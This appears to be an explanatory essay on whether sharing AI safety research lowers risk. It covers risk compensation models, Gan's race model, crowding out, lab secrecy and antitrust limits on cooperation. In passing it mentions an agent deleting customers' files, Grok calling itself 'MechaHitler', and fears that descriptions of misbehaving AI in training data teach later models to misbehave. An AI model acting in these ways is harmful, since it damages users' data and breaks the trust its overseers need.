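A rival that receives a safety method may use it to take bigger risks, which economists call risk compensation. According to *Notes on risk compensation*, a well-known 1975 study by Peltzman found that drivers largely offset improvements in car safety by driving more dangerously, though many later studies have found little or no such effect.

In an invented example, the hazard a rival poses is proportional to its capability divided by its safety knowledge. Shared results double its safety knowledge, which would halve the hazard if nothing else changed. If the rival responds by raising its capability by 50 percent, the hazard falls to 1.5/2, or 0.75 times its old level, but if it raises capability by 150 percent, the hazard rises to 2.5/2, or 1.25 times.

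In general, if safety knowledge grows by a factor m and capability by a factor n, the hazard changes by a factor n/m. Sharing therefore makes the rival more dangerous only if capability grows by a larger percentage than safety knowledge. If the hazard rises faster than capability, a smaller capability gain is enough to cancel the safety gain. For example, if the hazard is proportional to the square of capability, a 41 percent increase in capability cancels a doubling of safety knowledge.

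The rival also needs time to build the stronger model. If it takes six months to raise capability by 150 percent, the hazard is half its old level during those months and 1.25 times its old level afterwards. The total danger since the results were shared would exceed what it would have been without them only after 18 months. Researchers could find a better safety method before then.

#### Why one firm might cancel the whole gain

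*Notes on risk compensation* explains how far a single developer would go if it had no rivals. The developer does no safety research of its own and takes safety knowledge S as given. It then chooses capability C to maximise

(C + k) × e^(−C/S)

The developer's expected payoff is the probability of avoiding a catastrophe multiplied by its payoff if it avoids one. That payoff is C + k, where C is capability and k is the value the developer places on a world without its AI, compared with zero for a catastrophe. A small increase in capability raises the payoff by a proportion 1/(C + k) per unit and lowers the probability of avoiding a catastrophe by a proportion 1/S per unit. The developer stops adding capability when the two proportions are equal, at C = S − k, or builds nothing if S is less than k.

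If k is zero, capability rises in step with safety knowledge and the chance of catastrophe stays at 63 percent. If k is positive, meaning the developer prefers no AI to a catastrophe, more safety knowledge makes a catastrophe more likely. The table uses k = 1, and its last two columns limit capability to 3, perhaps because nobody yet knows how to build anything stronger.

| Safety knowledge | Capability, no limit | Chance of catastrophe | Capability, limit of 3 | Chance of catastrophe |
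|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0% |
| 2 | 1 | 39% | 1 | 39% |
| 4 | 3 | 53% | 3 | 53% |
| 8 | 7 | 58% | 3 | 31% |
| 16 | 15 | 61% | 3 | 17% |

Aviation followed a path like the one in the last column. If aeroplanes were still as dangerous as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, hardly anyone would fly and there would be fewer crashes. Once planes were safe enough for wide use, further safety work made each flight much safer, because airlines had little to gain from flying more recklessly.

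Compensation therefore happens only if developers are holding back because of danger. A commenter on *Notes on risk compensation* doubted that they were, and its author agreed that developers showed little restraint at the time but thought this might change. The delays of 2026 suggest that it has. A better safeguard against hacking, for example, might have shortened Anthropic's delay of Mythos.

#### Adding competition

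Trager, Bova, Emery-Xu, Stafford and Dafoe (2022) use their safety-performance trade-off model to study the same problem among competing firms. Each firm has a curve showing the safest system it can build at each level of performance. A safety breakthrough raises the curve, so a firm that keeps performance the same gets a safer system. But the firm can also move along the new curve to higher performance, which improves its chance of beating its rivals. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* explains that competition can eliminate the whole gain in safety.

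In the model, firms can increase performance only up to a limit, beyond which it becomes too expensive. A firm at this limit cannot respond to a safety breakthrough by increasing performance, so the breakthrough always makes it safer. Firms that care little about safety are the most likely to be at the limit, so a safety method may do the most good when they use it. Moderately careful firms still have room to increase performance, so a small breakthrough may leave them no safer. Only a breakthrough large enough to bring them to the limit is sure to reduce the danger.

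Modeling Cooperation lists three other cases in which safety work can reduce risk:

- The method works on current systems but not on much stronger ones, so it gives firms less reason to build the stronger ones.
- Only the leading firm gets the method.
- The trailing firm gets the method when the leader is already at the performance boundary.

Judging from the last two cases, a leader that is holding back because of danger might do better to keep a method private, but one already going as fast as it can might make the race safer by sharing it.

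Total risk can even rise above its original level, but only if the improvement works at every level of performance and the rule that determines the winner has a particular mathematical form. Modeling Cooperation considers this highly unlikely in practice. The model leaves out safety methods that push the performance boundary outwards, as RLHF arguably did. Readers can try other values in GovAI's *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App*.

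### Publishing capability findings

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan concludes that the race slows if every developer publishes all its findings at once, including those about capabilities.

The model has three equal developers, each choosing what share of its compute to put into capability research. Finishing a month earlier benefits a developer in two ways. Its profits arrive sooner, which is worth 0.25 percent, and it has a better chance of winning a commercial prize for market leadership, which is worth 2.5 percent. It bears only a third of the cost of the added danger, because a catastrophe would also destroy the other two companies' profits. It therefore accepts a month's delay only if the delay lowers the cumulative hazard (the hazard added up over the whole period) by at least

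3 × (0.25% + 2.5%) = 8.25%

If all three developers publish every capability finding immediately, they share a single frontier, so nobody can get ahead and the 2.5 percent reward for speed disappears. One developer's research also advances that frontier by only a third as much as if all three had done it, so the developer gets a third of the time saved and bears a third of the danger. These two reductions cancel out, and the developer accepts a month's delay for a reduction in danger of only 0.25 percent.

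| In Gan's main scenario | Compute for capability research | Time to finish | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Findings stay private | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Findings stay private, but speed does not affect who wins the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Everyone publishes at once | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Delaying publication restores part of the reward, because the publisher keeps its head start until the findings come out. In Gan's scenario, each month of lead multiplies a developer's odds of beating a given rival by about 1.08. When three developers are level, each wins 33 percent of the time. A developer that leads both rivals by one month wins 35 percent of the time, rising to 44 percent with a six-month lead and 55 percent with a twelve-month lead. A six-month embargo on every finding would therefore preserve a good deal of the incentive to race.

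Private research has a similar effect, since a developer can still get ahead with what it keeps private. Published findings would also reach foreign companies, which are not included in the model. A developer that published alone would probably just lose its lead, because its rivals would still be hiding their findings. The calculation covers the danger of losing control of AI but not the danger of misuse, which open publication could increase. It also relies on safety research making progress during the delay. Without that progress, publication would not slow anyone down.

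#### Why safety findings are different

Developers still compete commercially after safety findings are published, because each has its own capability research and still gains by finishing first. Gan does not model this, but one of the paper's calculations comes fairly close by making safety research more or less productive at all three developers.

| Productivity of safety research (baseline = 1) | Chance of catastrophe if speed stays the same | Compute that developers then choose for capability research | Chance of catastrophe after they respond |
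|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 86% | 95% | 89% |
| 1 | 75% | 50% | 75% |
| 1.25 | 63% | 61% | 66% |
| 1.5 | 51% | 78% | 59% |
| 2 | 32% | 95% | 44% |

Above the baseline, developers respond to better safety research by racing faster, which cancels 26 to 34 percent of the safety gain. When the productivity of safety research is between 0.75 and 1, improving it slows the race because each month of waiting adds more protection. Sharing safety results could therefore slow developers down if safety research is currently unproductive, but speed them up if it is already going well.

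The model probably overstates how much developers would rush, because it leaves customers' payments out of their decisions. In two of the rows, developers put 95 percent of their chips into capability research and 5 percent into safety, leaving none to serve customers, whose payments a real company would need.

The same problem affects Gan's figures for safety spending. If every developer must put 25 percent of its compute into safety, all three put the remaining 75 percent into capability research, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 54 percent. Adding a common limit on speed would lower it to 4 percent. Publishing or auditing the share of compute spent on safety may raise that share but does not remove the reward for finishing first.

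### Could safety research help careless firms too much?

Some people who worry about AI argue that safety research can increase total risk, even when each result is correct and useful. The argument has four premises:

1. Published safety methods reach careless developers as well as careful ones.
2. Safety problems were holding those careless developers back.
3. With the new methods, they release stronger models, or release them sooner.
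4. The added danger outweighs the protection that the methods provide.

Careless developers may not adopt the shared safety methods, which would make the first premise false. They would adopt a method like RLHF, which makes a model easier to sell, but they might skip an expensive test. They could then overtake careful developers, unless a law required everyone to run the test.

The second premise is doubtful for a developer that ignores danger, since it would have released its model despite the danger. Commercial faults could still prevent or delay the release. An agent that deletes customers' files will not sell, however little its developer cares about catastrophes. A method that fixes this fault could bring the agent to market while leaving a rarer and more serious fault in place.

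Publishing a safety method can raise or lower total risk, depending largely on what would have happened without it. Suppose a developer releases a model only if it believes the chance of catastrophe is below 10 percent, and a published method lowers that chance from 15 to 8 percent. The developer now releases a model it would have held back, so the risk from that model rises from zero to 8 percent. But if a less careful company would have released a similar model at 15 percent anyway, and it adopts the method, the risk from its model falls from 15 to 8 percent.

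The argument is weaker if even one developer is not holding back. It applies more to moderately careful firms, whose decisions a better method can change, than to the most careless ones.

Developers may also overestimate how well a method works. In the one-firm model with k at zero, a developer that believes it has twice as much safety knowledge as it does builds a model twice as capable as it otherwise would. The chance of catastrophe is then 86 percent instead of 63. This is a good reason to publish safeguards together with tests that expose weak ones. The commenter who doubted that developers were holding back also pointed out that much technical safety work helps people agree on how large the risks are. With less disagreement, the most optimistic developer is less likely to press ahead while the others wait.

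#### Work that firms would have done anyway

Outside safety research can also displace a company's own, which economists call crowding out. Suppose a developer thinks it worth spending up to $100 million on defences against trick prompts. If a foundation pays for $30 million of the same work and publishes it, the developer can stop at $70 million. Total safety work is unchanged, and the developer has $30 million more for other things, possibly capability research. In Tsoy's model, a provider's safety training displaces its clients' own in the same way.

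Displacement should be strongest for faults that already cost companies money. It probably became stronger after the break-ins of summer 2026, which gave developers more reason of their own to work on controlling agents. It should be weaker for research that no company expects to profit from, such as work on risks that arise between different companies' agents. Even ordinary safety work may add something if it comes earlier than a company's own or reaches a developer that would have spent nothing on it.

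Some people go further and argue that preventing small accidents removes pressure for regulation. *On closed-door AI safety research* raises this possibility about the time xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". If xAI had used other companies' safety methods to prevent it, the public would have had one less obvious example of what can go wrong. The argument depends on accidents leading to useful rules, which is far from certain, and the people hurt in an accident are harmed whether or not such rules follow.

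### What developers keep to themselves

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. The report relied on seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Researchers had to convince several colleagues before publishing, and "strategic" papers on generative AI faced a six-month embargo. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* adds that the company blocked some papers altogether.

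These limits apply mainly to capability findings that could help competitors, but they also affect safety findings. Former researchers said DeepMind had become reluctant to publish papers that made its Gemini models look less capable or less safe than rivals such as GPT-4. Outsiders would then see too few reports of danger and could easily overestimate the models' safety.

Secrecy may also lead staff to leave a company. Fortune's *Google DeepMind losing talent to rival AI labs, startups, new data show* (2026) reports that, of the people who left DeepMind in the previous 12 months, 25 percent went to Anthropic, 21 percent to Meta and 14 percent to OpenAI. Zeki, which compiled the figures, suggests that the publication rules may have weakened one of DeepMind's main attractions for researchers. The only evidence for this is that the rules and the departures came at about the same time, and people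 could also have left for better pay or prospects. But if the rules do cause people to leave, DeepMind's rivals gain researchers who know much of what the embargo was meant to protect.

Current and former OpenAI employees have given conflicting accounts of how openly the company shares its safety work. Calvin French-Owen, a former employee, wrote in July 2025 that the company had not published most of it. Leo Gao, a researcher there, said that it had published most of its research relevant to existential risk. Steven Adler, another former employee, said he had met resistance when his research drew attention to such risks. The disagreement may be partly about what counts as safety work, since French-Owen was describing a much wider range, including defences against hate speech and abuse.

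A senior Anthropic employee said in late 2023 that the company's policy was to publish safety research even when this hurt it commercially, though it did not publish everything. Another researcher there later said that staff were generally free to publish but weighed the benefit against the effort. *On closed-door AI safety research*, which contains most of these accounts, expresses confidence that the leading developers keep some safety research private, but much less confidence about why.

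#### Reasons for secrecy

Developers may withhold safety results partly for commercial reasons. A developer may want customers to see it as the only safe choice, or hope to comply with a future law before its rivals can. It may also hide a method that is too expensive to use, because critics would ask why the developer wasn't using it. A former policy researcher at OpenAI said it was much harder to publish a problem without a solution.

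A 2025 study by Sandhaus and colleagues found that companies developing self-driving cars were reluctant to share crash data, partly because they regarded safety knowledge as a competitive advantage. These companies have more reason than AI developers to keep this knowledge to themselves, because regulators will not let them sell a car until they have shown that it is safe. If governments imposed similar release rules on AI, developers might do more safety research and share less of it.

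Secrecy can also protect the public. Details of a successful attack on a released model could help criminals, and some safety findings would also make models more capable. Published descriptions of misbehaving AI could end up in training data and teach later models to misbehave. The experiment in which invented documents about well-behaved AI changed a model's choices makes this worry more credible. Publishing early results could also cause a false alarm.

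Much research probably goes unpublished simply because writing a good paper takes weeks, and researchers may not think a series of small engineering improvements is worth that time. Short, informal research notes would make these results quicker to share.

When companies keep safety results secret, several of them have to pay for the same research, and outsiders have to guess which problems nobody is working on. One possible advantage of secrecy is that a less careful company cannot simply copy its rivals' methods and has to build its own safety team. That team may understand the methods better, and the chips and salary money it uses are no longer available for capability research.

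### Sharing between companies and competition law

Developers can also share results with each other without publishing them. In 2023, several of them set up the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed an agreement through the Forum to exchange information about threats, vulnerabilities and worrying new capabilities. From what is public, the agreement covers dangers that developers discover but not methods for making models safer, and it is unclear how binding it is.

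In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic worked together, each running its own safety tests on the other's models. They tested only models that were already on sale, so the tests could not have stopped a dangerous release.

Deeper cooperation could conflict with competition law. Felstead (2025) explains in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that US courts normally treat agreements to fix prices, divide markets or limit output as illegal, whatever their purpose. The courts judge most other agreements between competitors by weighing the benefits against the harm to competition.

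| Form of cooperation | Legal risk, in Felstead's analysis |
|---|---|
| Testing each other's models, sharing incident reports or building test models together | Low |
| One developer pausing by its own decision | Low |
| Pausing because a law requires it | None |
| Pausing when a shared auditor finds a danger in another company's model | Uncertain |
| Signing a contract to pause together | Considerable |
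| Exchanging planned release dates or prices | Considerable |
| Agreeing on a minimum price for safer models | Very high |

The law therefore interferes least with sharing safety results and most with agreements to slow down. In the race models, a developer often waits only if it is confident its rival will too. Exchanging release dates would give developers some of that confidence, but they could also use the exchange to reduce competition.

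Felstead thinks most safety cooperation would probably survive a legal challenge. Uncertainty can still discourage it, because investigations are expensive and both the government and private companies can sue. In 2024, Anthropic asked US regulators for guidance on what the law allows. That December, the regulators instead withdrew their general guidelines from 2000 on cooperation between competitors. This may have mattered little to the leading AI developers, because the guidelines protected cooperation between firms with no more than 20 percent of a market, or research with at least three independent competitors, and frontier developers would often have failed both tests.

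The National Cooperative Research and Production Act still gives companies that do joint research some protection from antitrust claims. Courts must weigh the benefits of the research, and companies that notify the government in advance can limit the damages they might have to pay. Joint work on safety tests would probably qualify, but the act excludes agreements that restrict output. Felstead suggests amending it to allow temporary pauses after specific dangers appear, and also supports a draft law, modelled on a 2015 exemption for sharing information about cybersecurity threats, that would exempt exchanges of information about frontier risks.

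On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which calls for more cooperation. Each company promised internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. Gan notes that the accord has no penalties and no limit on speed, and does not require companies to publish their audits. Crowell & Moring, a law firm, warned in October that the meetings might raise antitrust concerns. The companies' safest defence would be that the law requires them to cooperate, but they cannot claim this because the accord is voluntary.
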